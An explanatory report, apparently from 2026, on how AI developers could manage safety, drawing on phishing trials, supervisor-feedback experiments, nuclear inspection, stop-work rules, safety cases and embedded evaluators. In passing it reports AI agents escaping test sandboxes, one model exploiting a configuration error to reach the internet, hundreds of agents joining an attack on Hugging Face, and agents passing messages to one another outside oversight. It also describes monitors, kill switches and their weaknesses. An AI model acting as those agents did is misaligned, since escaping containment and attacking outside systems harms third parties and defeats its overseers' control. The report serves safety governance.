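The best test of awareness training against a digital hazard took place at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its own staff emails that try to trick them into clicking a link. In 2023, the hospital system randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each employee one such email a month. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a web page about spotting phishing emails. The page was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or about the email in question. People in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error message.

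Training reduced the odds that an employee would click on a simulated phishing email by 9.5%, and the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average. Click rates varied far more with the content of the email. A fake password reset got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%. For the vacation email, the click rate was 31.0% in the untrained group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in the four trained groups. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

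Most people hardly looked at the training. Depending on the version, they closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, and completed only 24% of the sessions. People who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had started one but not finished. The exercise may have taught them something, or people who finish them may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because finishing the plain-text version brought no such benefit, but they leave the question open.

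The hospital system also required a security course every year. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This comparison was not randomised, and the study had no group that had never taken the course.

Staff at AI companies use email too, and a stolen password is one route to a model's weights, so this result applies to them fairly directly. AI researchers may be harder to fool than hospital staff, but an attacker may need to fool only one of them. Suppose an attacker sends 50 employees an email that fools 10% of untrained people, and training cuts that to 8.3%. If people click independently of each other, the chance that at least one clicks falls from 99.5% to 98.7%. Clicking does not by itself give the attacker a password, and the study did not measure whether people went on to enter theirs. Still, Ho and colleagues have good reason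 to suggest spending the money on technical protection, such as physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site.

Training might get people to report suspicious emails sooner, which the trial did not measure. One early report can protect everyone else who received the same email.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of courses about AI hazards. Ho and colleagues think staff ignored the training because security is secondary to the work they are doing on the computer, and a researcher with a deadline would probably treat an annual module on AI risk the same way. Training should have a better chance when the hazard is part of the job, as it was for the Swedish telephone workers who practised handling skids in a simulator. An AI company could give the engineers who set up evaluations a sandbox with a hidden open connection and see who finds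 it before starting a test. It could also have on-call staff rehearse the decision to halt a run. These exercises are untested too, but the company would at least see whether its engineers were improving.

### Supervisors and executives

Nearly every company says that safety comes first, so employees learn little from hearing an executive repeat it. They learn more from what happens when safety and speed conflict. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, argue that workers work out the real priorities from everyday exchanges with their supervisor. Slides on the same project (Zohar, 2014) give examples such as "Take a break if you're tired" and "This job must be completed on time". An earlier study, *Multilevel model of safety climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005), supports this emphasis on supervisors.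 It found that a company's overall safety climate was linked to how safely people behaved only through the climate in their own work group.

Zohar and Polachek then tested whether changing what supervisors say would have other effects. In a factory that built large metal structures, with 364 workers in 26 teams, they assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to receive none. Students phoned seven to nine workers from each team at random times and asked about their last conversation with their supervisor. The workers rated how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor, from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

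Each supervisor in the feedback group saw a bar chart of his own ratings beside the group's average and chose a target for each bar. He had two sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. The graduate students who ran the sessions had about an hour's training and gave no advice on how to reach the targets.

| Measure | Feedback group, before → after | No feedback, before → after |
|---|---|---|
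| Perceived importance of safety to the supervisor (1–3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 |
| Perceived importance of speed to the supervisor (1–3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 |
| Safety climate survey (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Outside safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The audit scores are the most convincing result because they came from two outside consultants who did not know which group each team was in. The study did not count injuries. A follow-up planned for a year later fell through when the factory changed owners, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. One supervisor picked for feedback refused because he was about to retire, and the researchers swapped him with another supervisor, which slightly weakens the randomisation.

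The comparison group also provides a rough test of an executive message by itself. The head of manufacturing told all 26 supervisors at a meeting that management backed the project, which aimed to close the gap between the company's safety policy and its practice on the shop floor. Thirteen of them then got no feedback, and their teams' climate and audit scores barely moved. One meeting is a weak version of a leadership campaign, but executives who rely on speeches and company-wide emails can probably expect little from them.

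Concern about speed is likely to be the main obstacle at an AI company. Afterwards, workers in the feedback group reported a lighter workload and thought their supervisors cared much less about speed. Zohar and Polachek did not measure production, so the improvement may have come with lower output. A developer racing its rivals would want to know whether output fell before copying the method.

Middle managers can pass on pressure from above or shield their teams from it. In an earlier experiment, described in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, Zohar (2002) gave supervisors weekly feedback and showed the same information to their section managers, who used it to tell the supervisors that safety was a priority. An AI company might need something similar, because research leads usually get their deadlines from someone else.

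### Who supervises a research team and its agents?

A flat research team may have no foreman, and its members may take their cues from the researcher who allocates computing time, the colleague who reviews their code or the manager of the next launch. A company could find out by copying the phone calls and asking staff who last told them what to prioritise, and whether that person mentioned any checks. The person they name may not have a management title, but should still get the feedback.

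An AI agent gets its priorities from an engineer's instructions and from the scores used to train it. Every engineer who runs agents is therefore a kind of supervisor, including junior staff who have never managed anyone. Like a foreman, an engineer can describe a task in detail but leave out what is off limits. A score that counts only finished tasks also rewards finishing, even if the instructions set limits.

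The data for the kind of feedback Zohar and Polachek gave should be easier to collect at an AI developer than in a factory. They relied on workers' memories of conversations, but an AI company can log each instruction and what the agent did next. Each month it could show engineers how often they had stated the limits and how often their agents had crossed them, alongside the team's average.

Scale is a problem because the factory's supervisors had about 14 workers each, while the message board at OpenAI had about 1,200 agents, far more than a person could follow. The experiment's effect also depended on workers judging what their boss would reward, and no study has shown that agents respond similarly to an engineer's signals. The engineer's message also has to be true, unlike Anthropic's assurance to Claude that it had no internet access.

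### Safety engineers from nuclear power and aviation

David Robinson wants AI developers to run like a nuclear plant or a busy airport, and complained that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with a background in nuclear or aviation safety. Hiring people from those industries would be an obvious start, and they could bring at least three skills that AI companies need.

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to find dangerous situations before an accident. One of the newer methods is System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could cause them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back to each of them. The analyst then looks for control actions that would be dangerous if taken, not taken or taken at the wrong time, and asks how each could happen.

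In a hacking evaluation, the loss might be a break-in at an outside company, and the dangerous condition might be an agent with a route to the internet. The on-call staff control the evaluation and can stop it, so failing to stop it while agents are getting through the network would be an unsafe action. This could happen if, for example, another team has seen the agents' messages but has no channel to the on-call staff. OpenAI had roughly this problem in June 2026. An analyst could have spotted the missing channel without knowing what the agents were capable of.

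*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tried STPA on three AI systems: a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that STPA's steps work for AI but need adapting, because models can be opaque, act with some autonomy and produce complex output. They did not test it on agents with hacking abilities. Their case studies show that the method can find hazards, but not that companies using it have fewer accidents.

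AI companies could also learn to control changes. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after the plant had removed a cracked reactor and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. Chemical companies now commonly review the hazards of such a change before making it. If OpenAI had done a similar review before restarting its evaluations in July, reviewers would probably have asked why the agents had been misusing the shared software.

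Air accident investigators could also help after an incident. They are used to asking why a decision made sense to the person who made it, and to keeping that question separate from discipline. After the dismissals in October, OpenAI's staff may need some persuading that investigation and discipline are separate.

These specialists would know much less about what a new model might do. Reactor designers can calculate how a core behaves, set limits on temperature and pressure, and estimate from years of records how often a valve fails. A new model has no such records, and its developer may discover an ability only after training. Rismani and colleagues point out that safety engineers have usually worked on technology where everyone agrees what an accident is, such as a plane crash, whereas people disagree about many of the harms from AI. Nuclear engineers would also be used to plants that change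 slowly. New hires would therefore need to work alongside researchers who understand the models and security specialists who are used to thinking about an opponent.

No frontier developer appears to have announced a senior hire from nuclear or aviation safety by early October 2026, although companies rarely publicise ordinary recruitment. OpenAI's most prominent safety hire that year was Dylan Scandinaro, who became head of preparedness in February, with the job of preparing for severe risks from its models. According to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, he came from Anthropic and had been a product manager at Google DeepMind, with earlier experience at companies including Palantir and Everyday Robots. Sam Altman called him the best candidate he had met "anywhere". Scandinaro probably understands AI models much better than an airline's safety manager would, so he may have been the right choice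 for that job, but hiring him did not add the experience Robinson found missing.

### One executive for research and safety

New experts will change little if nobody has to listen to them, so it matters who they report to. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who now oversaw both research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and his interim replacement, Saachi Jain, reported to Glaese. These details come from a Wired report relayed by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the change as the latest in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams.

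Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

This argument has some merit. Removing a hazard during design usually works better than adding a warning at the end, and safety staff who see a model only just before launch have little chance to remove hazards this way. The factory experiment aimed to get supervisors to discuss safety as part of the production problem in front of them, instead of adding a general reminder to be careful. A single executive over both teams could do the same for researchers. But in the memo, Chen treats the faster schedule as a given that safety has to keep up with, and staff may well have read it as a message about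 speed.

This arrangement makes safety decisions less independent. Glaese is now responsible for research progress as well as safety, so when a test result threatens a deadline, she may have to decide against one of her own responsibilities. She can also settle disputes that two executives would once have taken to their boss, without anyone above her hearing of them. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators criticised NASA for making its safety staff depend on the shuttle programme for money. They recommended a separate technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost.

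OpenAI's record so far doesn't show which consideration matters more. Wired reported the change on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began, but the agents' behaviour and the missed warnings dated from May and June, when safety still had its own head. Having separate teams had not ensured that information reached the group that needed it. OpenAI shelved its Astra launch in September under the new structure, so the merger has not stopped the company from holding a model back. It is not publicly known who made that decision or whether anyone in research opposed it.

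A company could place most of its safety staff inside research teams, where they would see problems early, and have a small group report to the chief executive or the board. That group would review the most important decisions, such as launches and restarts after an incident. In 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a launch, and that committee could play part of this role. It would still depend on someone telling it about a disagreement, and the people best placed to do so now report to Glaese.

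## Do built-in limits and stopping rules do more than changing attitudes?

A limit built into the computers that run the models works whether or not anyone reports a problem, whereas OpenAI's board committee can delay a launch only if somebody tells it about one. In the review by Dyreborg and colleagues, engineering controls reduced injuries more than any other approach, and work on safety climate achieved little. AI developers would therefore probably gain more from changing what their systems allow than from changing how staff feel about safety, although the review mostly covered everyday injuries.

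### The hierarchy of controls at an AI developer

| Level, strongest first | Example at an AI developer | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the hazard | Not training a model to have a dangerous capability | Leaders keeping to the decision |
| Engineering control | A test environment with no route to the internet | Engineers finding gaps before the model does |
| Administrative control: two-person approval | Someone from another team must agree before a halted test restarts | That person looking properly and feeling free to refuse |
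| Administrative control: written procedure | A checklist for confirming that the environment is sealed | Staff doing every step before the test, not after it |
| Warning | An email asking staff to take care with test environments | People reading it, remembering it and acting on it |

A company that never trains a dangerous capability does not need to contain it. OpenAI has taken this position on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The company wrote that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

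A limit on AI capabilities only helps if the company can tell when a model is approaching it. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which the industry could raise as safety techniques improve. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare across laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore exceed the intended limit without its score showing it.

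Dangerous abilities also overlap with ones that customers pay for, since a model that can find flaws in its user's code can find them in other people's. Smaller hazards are easier to remove. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI removed shared services that might have had security flaws. Removing those services also prevents agents from using them to leave messages for one another.

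OpenAI has done more at the engineering level. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, in an isolated computing cluster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the training job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI can also stop any research job through a system called Control Room, which The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes. The software running a model needs permission from Control Room before it produces an answer, and Control Room denies permission for any job that someone has stopped. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, frontier research models produce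 nothing until it is working again. Train air brakes work similarly, coming on when the brake pipe loses pressure. This description comes from OpenAI, and no outsider appears to have published a test of the system.

Isolation is a weaker control on a capable agent than a guard is on a saw blade, because the agent can look for gaps. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its test environments, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and it accepts that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Isolation should still rank above a checklist, because an agent that can escape from a sealed environment could also escape from one that an engineer forgot to seal.

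Software can enforce two-person approval by refusing to restart a test until both people have agreed, but it cannot ensure that the second person considers the decision carefully. A colleague with the same deadline is a poor choice of second approver. Warnings are the weakest control for people, though an AI developer can also give them to the agent. Google said that Gemini stopped each time it identified a target as real, so telling a model what is off limits may help. However, a developer that relied on such warnings would be depending on the model it was testing to follow them.

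### Who can stop the work?

Many American companies give every worker stop-work authority. The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) defines this as the right to stop unsafe work until the hazard has been investigated and resolved to the satisfaction of workers, the union and management. The usual procedure is to stop, notify, correct and resume. A sample policy in IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect* gives employees both the authority and an "obligation" to stop a task that worries them, so they can't excuse silence by saying that stopping was optional.

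Employees' authority to stop work normally comes from a company policy or a union contract. US law requires employers to keep workplaces free of hazards but does not give employees this authority, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. The federal regulator encourages employers to grant it if they want to join a scheme that recognises exemplary workplaces.

Workers often don't stop unsafe work even when they have the authority to do so. According to ISHN's *The Stop Work Authority Approach*, the person taking the risk may be more senior, or the observer may know little about the task. Observers may also have worked the same way for years without harm. When several people are watching, each may wait for someone else to act (the bystander effect). Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had authority to stop work in April 2010, but the crew accepted the result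 of a pressure test that should have alarmed them. The explosion that followed killed 11 people.

Companies usually rely on assertiveness training and a written policy to get workers to stop unsafe work. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, cite a focus-group study which found that these measures do not necessarily address the most common influences on a worker's decision to stop. The study also found that stopping can take different forms. For instance, a worker may change how she does a job without announcing a stop, which a company that counts only formal stops would miss.

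In Toyota's car plants, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. Pulling the cord takes little courage because people do it all the time and it usually brings help instead of blame.

An AI company could make it similarly easy to stop work. Restarting a refinery unit is dangerous, and the Texas City explosion happened during a start-up. A training run can usually resume from a saved copy of the model, so a false alarm mostly causes delay. But managers under production pressure are especially reluctant to accept delays. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the summer's attacks, worried that nobody was monitoring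 new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the emails, but the employees spoke anonymously. With stop-work authority, they could have halted the tests until the executives answered their concern.

Staff would find the authority easier to use if the company wrote down what should trigger a stop, such as an agent reaching the internet or a monitor failing. A junior engineer would then only have to recognise the event, not win an argument about how serious it is. OpenAI does this with a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In September it also proposed that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.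 This addresses the bystander effect, because the run would pause even if everyone waited for somebody else to respond.

### An allowance for containment failures

Software companies use error budgets as numerical stopping rules. A 99.9% availability target, for example, allows 43 minutes of downtime a month. Engineers who want to release features and engineers who want stability agree on the limit beforehand, so they don't have to argue about each release. A team that hasn't used up its downtime can take some risks.

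A percentage target would be far too lenient for containment. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in 141,006 evaluation runs. If each break-in happened in a separate run, 99.998% of runs had none, and a 99.9% target would have allowed 141 break-ins.

A laboratory could instead work backwards from the harm it wants to prevent. Suppose it wants at most a 1% chance per year that an agent reaches an outside system, and its test environment has an inner and an outer layer of containment. If the outer layer stops 99 out of every 100 agents that get past the inner one, the laboratory can allow about one inner breach a year (1 × 0.01 = 1%). If it runs 100,000 tests a month and the inner layer fails once in 10,000 tests, there will be ten inner breaches a month, and it will reach its yearly limit in about three days. After one inner breach, all tests of that kind would have to stop until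 staff had explained it and repaired the layer. These figures are invented, but they show how strict such a rule becomes when a laboratory runs many tests.

The calculation also assumes that the outer layer stops 99% of agents whichever model is running, and that breaches happen independently. A more capable model could suddenly lower that percentage. About 700 agents joined one attack at OpenAI, so a single weakness can produce many failures at once. Past breaches are therefore a much weaker guide to future breaches than a website's past outages are to its outages next month.

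Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. In September, Frenkel and colleagues counted about a dozen incidents of serious misbehaviour by OpenAI's systems. In November, California's attorney general sued the company over 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Later discoveries may explain part of the difference, but a company with an allowance for failures would have a reason to prefer the narrower definition. Charging units for their staff's injuries seems to have distorted the figures at a US hospital in the same way. The people who count containment failures should therefore not be on the team whose tests would stop.

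The security researcher Sean Heelan objects to the idea of a tolerable number of incidents. He thinks an AI developer should guarantee that its training will not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and that any difficulty in guaranteeing this is the developer's problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would accept some expected interference if the damage were well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay. He sees unbounded damage as a very different situation.

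Heelan is right about break-ins, because the victims never agreed to the risk and one bad case may be too many. But applying his standard to every inner breach would leave a laboratory no room to learn from failures that its other layers caught, so a small allowance makes sense for those. For agents reaching outside systems, the allowance should be zero. That limit can't guarantee that no agent will ever do so, but it means testing stops the first time one does.

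### Safety cases

Stopping rules apply to work that has already begun. To decide whether it is safe to begin, companies in several hazardous industries write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that energy, petrochemical and transport companies used to demonstrate safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that following rules did not push companies to examine the whole system. The reviewer of a safety case treats the system as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

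Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a hacking evaluation, the objective might be that no agent reaches an outside system. The argument could be that the environment has no route to the internet, and that if one appeared, a monitor would detect it and stop the job. The evidence would include a connection test on the day of the evaluation, the results of attempts to break out, and records of how quickly past stops took effect. The scope would name the model and the environment, so a change to either would require a new review.

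Writing a safety case would probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular. The writer would have had to find evidence for the claim that Claude had no internet access, and would have discovered that no one had such evidence.

Safety cases for a model's release are harder to write. In one sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. No practical amount of testing could measure a probability that small. Buhl and colleagues argue instead that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried, and they allow for a year of expected improvements in how people use it. If improvements exceed that allowance, the safety case expires and the developer has to write a new one, which makes the safety case a kind of stopping rule.

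Anthropic thinks that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe they do. The evidence for shielded needles is far better. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using them for frontier AI as nascent.

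### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI published the proposal around the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused other training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

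Some of the guidelines say that during training, developers should check their training tasks for flaws, penalise models that exploit the test environment, and block a run if the model recognises too often that it is being tested. They should store the agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for its safety case and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

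Giving managers separate vetoes would be a real change, because one unconvinced manager could hold up a training run. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. The framework forbids releasing a model with dangerous capabilities until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the leaders judge what is sufficient.

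How much protection these vetoes give depends on how independent the managers are. If three managers each have an even chance of missing a flaw and they work separately, all three miss it one time in eight. If they all rely on the same summary from the training team, they may all miss it half the time. At OpenAI, one executive now oversees both research and safety, so the safety veto may be harder to use than it looks. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold all the power.

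Mowshowitz also wants OpenAI to treat an escape attempt as a misalignment incident even if the sandbox stops it or the agent gives up. That would count near misses as incidents, which seems right, though managers whose performance reviews include incidents might want fewer recorded. He thinks the guidelines as a whole would be a great improvement but doubts that they would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. They also cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company.

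OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It wrote that its advisory group "may" review these decisions, a weaker commitment than the one in the September proposal.

### Are limits hollow without the right culture?

David Robinson thinks the problem at OpenAI "isn't a missing rule", in the words of The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. People can follow any of these measures without achieving its purpose. Staff can get used to marking alerts as false just before the 30 minutes are up, the second approver can agree without looking, and a safety case can become mere paperwork. Anthropic's reviewers had dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments, and an extra alarm would not have helped if they had dismissed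 that too. OpenAI constantly checks whether any models are running outside Control Room, a precaution that makes sense only if somebody or something might try to bypass Control Room.

But good attitudes achieve little without built-in limits. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives had the attitude that a culture programme tries to produce, but the tests still went ahead.

A limit also leaves a record of the safety culture. If staff have to give a reason each time they mark an alert as false or restart a halted test, someone outside the team can later check a sample of these decisions. A company might find that one group overrides the rule ten times as often as another, or that overrides increase in the week before a launch. A climate survey would be unlikely to reveal this, because people may not notice their own habits. The record would show less if staff started work outside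 the system or kept their doubts to themselves.

Limits should take less effort to sustain than vigilance. Under a limit, the person who wants an exception has to argue for it, whereas without one somebody has to win the same argument before every launch, usually against people who want to release the model. New employees also work under the limit from their first day. The Norwegian metalworking company's rule on eye protection was still working after ten years.

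The financial cost can still be high. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, and that its stricter security had significantly delayed research. Whether the company keeps funding the monitoring and accepting the delays after people stop talking about Hugging Face will depend on its culture.

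## Can inspectors, auditors and rival companies keep a developer's practices sound?

Outsiders who visit regularly might notice that a developer has cut its monitoring or that its staff now dismiss alerts out of habit. The American nuclear power industry has relied for decades on such visits by inspectors from a body that the power companies set up.

### How nuclear plants inspect one another

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set its own standards and check that every plant met them. The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for two weeks or so. Some are permanent INPO staff, and others are on loan from other companies' plants. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, follow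 maintenance jobs and talk to plant staff at every level.

INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to sit among peers who know its rating. The ratings also affect what a company pays the industry's mutual insurer.

Federal law also requires reactor owners to contribute up to about $165 million per reactor if an accident at another company's reactor costs more than that company's insurance covers. Each company therefore has a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, a mutual dependence reflected in the title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

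INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses each reactor, stations inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and top executives left the following year. Private criticism from peers seems to have worked much better once the shutdown had cut off the plant's income.

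A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Rees credited INPO with much of the improvement. But INPO covered every plant from the start, so there is no comparison group, and in the same years the commission rewrote its rules, operators gained experience and owners closed some of the weaker plants. INPO's visits also did not prevent a serious lapse at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had a near miss in 1977. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Government inspectors had also missed the damage.

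### Which of these supports AI has

AI developers do not share liability, so if one company's model causes a disaster, its rivals owe the victims nothing and may even gain customers. By contrast, power companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies and could not take each other's customers. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI safety covers the whole industry, so AI companies do share some consequences, but this ties them together much less than a $165 million bill would.

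Insurance may be becoming a weaker check on developers' practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that insurers have asked governments to decide whether policies may exclude AI risks, and urges governments to answer quickly. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. The paper also proposes that governments buying AI require the developer to have explicit cover for AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to price them.

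The AI industry's closest counterpart to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which Amazon and Meta later joined. It publishes guidance on testing and safeguards, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It does not appear to send inspectors or rate its members. The self-regulation program that the US chemical industry started after the 1984 Bhopal disaster also had no outside inspection at first, and its members improved no faster than other companies.

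Rival AI companies know little about each other's practices. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in November that he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe and that "they also don't really know what we're doing", according to TheWrap. He called for shared standards and more openness between competitors.

METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, ran an exercise that came close to an INPO inspection. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four rival developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one containing only what the companies had agreed to disclose. It assessed companies instead of single models and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. But no chief executive had to hear their company rated in front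 of the others.

Developers could add that part without giving away much, since a rating of how reliably a company seals its test environments, or how often its staff override alerts, reveals little about how it trains models. Nuclear plants are inspected by engineers on loan from rivals, but AI developers probably should not be, because a visiting engineer could take home ideas worth billions of dollars. Neutral staff could inspect them instead if they protect secrets well. METR (2026) already sorts what companies tell it into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive information to a few people.

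### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Until then, outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's controls and norms as on its models. Apollo sells embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the attack supports it.

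Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September, and announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. Accenture and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, have more limited roles than METR.

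A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary widely.

| Evaluator and host | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its own findings; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute |
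| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents for six weeks | Its own report, with redactions, on released models only |

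At OpenAI, METR will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can set its own priorities. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

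OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to interview employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for inviting credible assessors voluntarily.

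The missing messages matter because OpenAI's leaders learned only late in the summer what some of their staff already knew. An assessor might have noticed this gap by reading both groups' discussions, but would have had almost no chance of finding it from a model and a set of test results alone.

### What they have found so far

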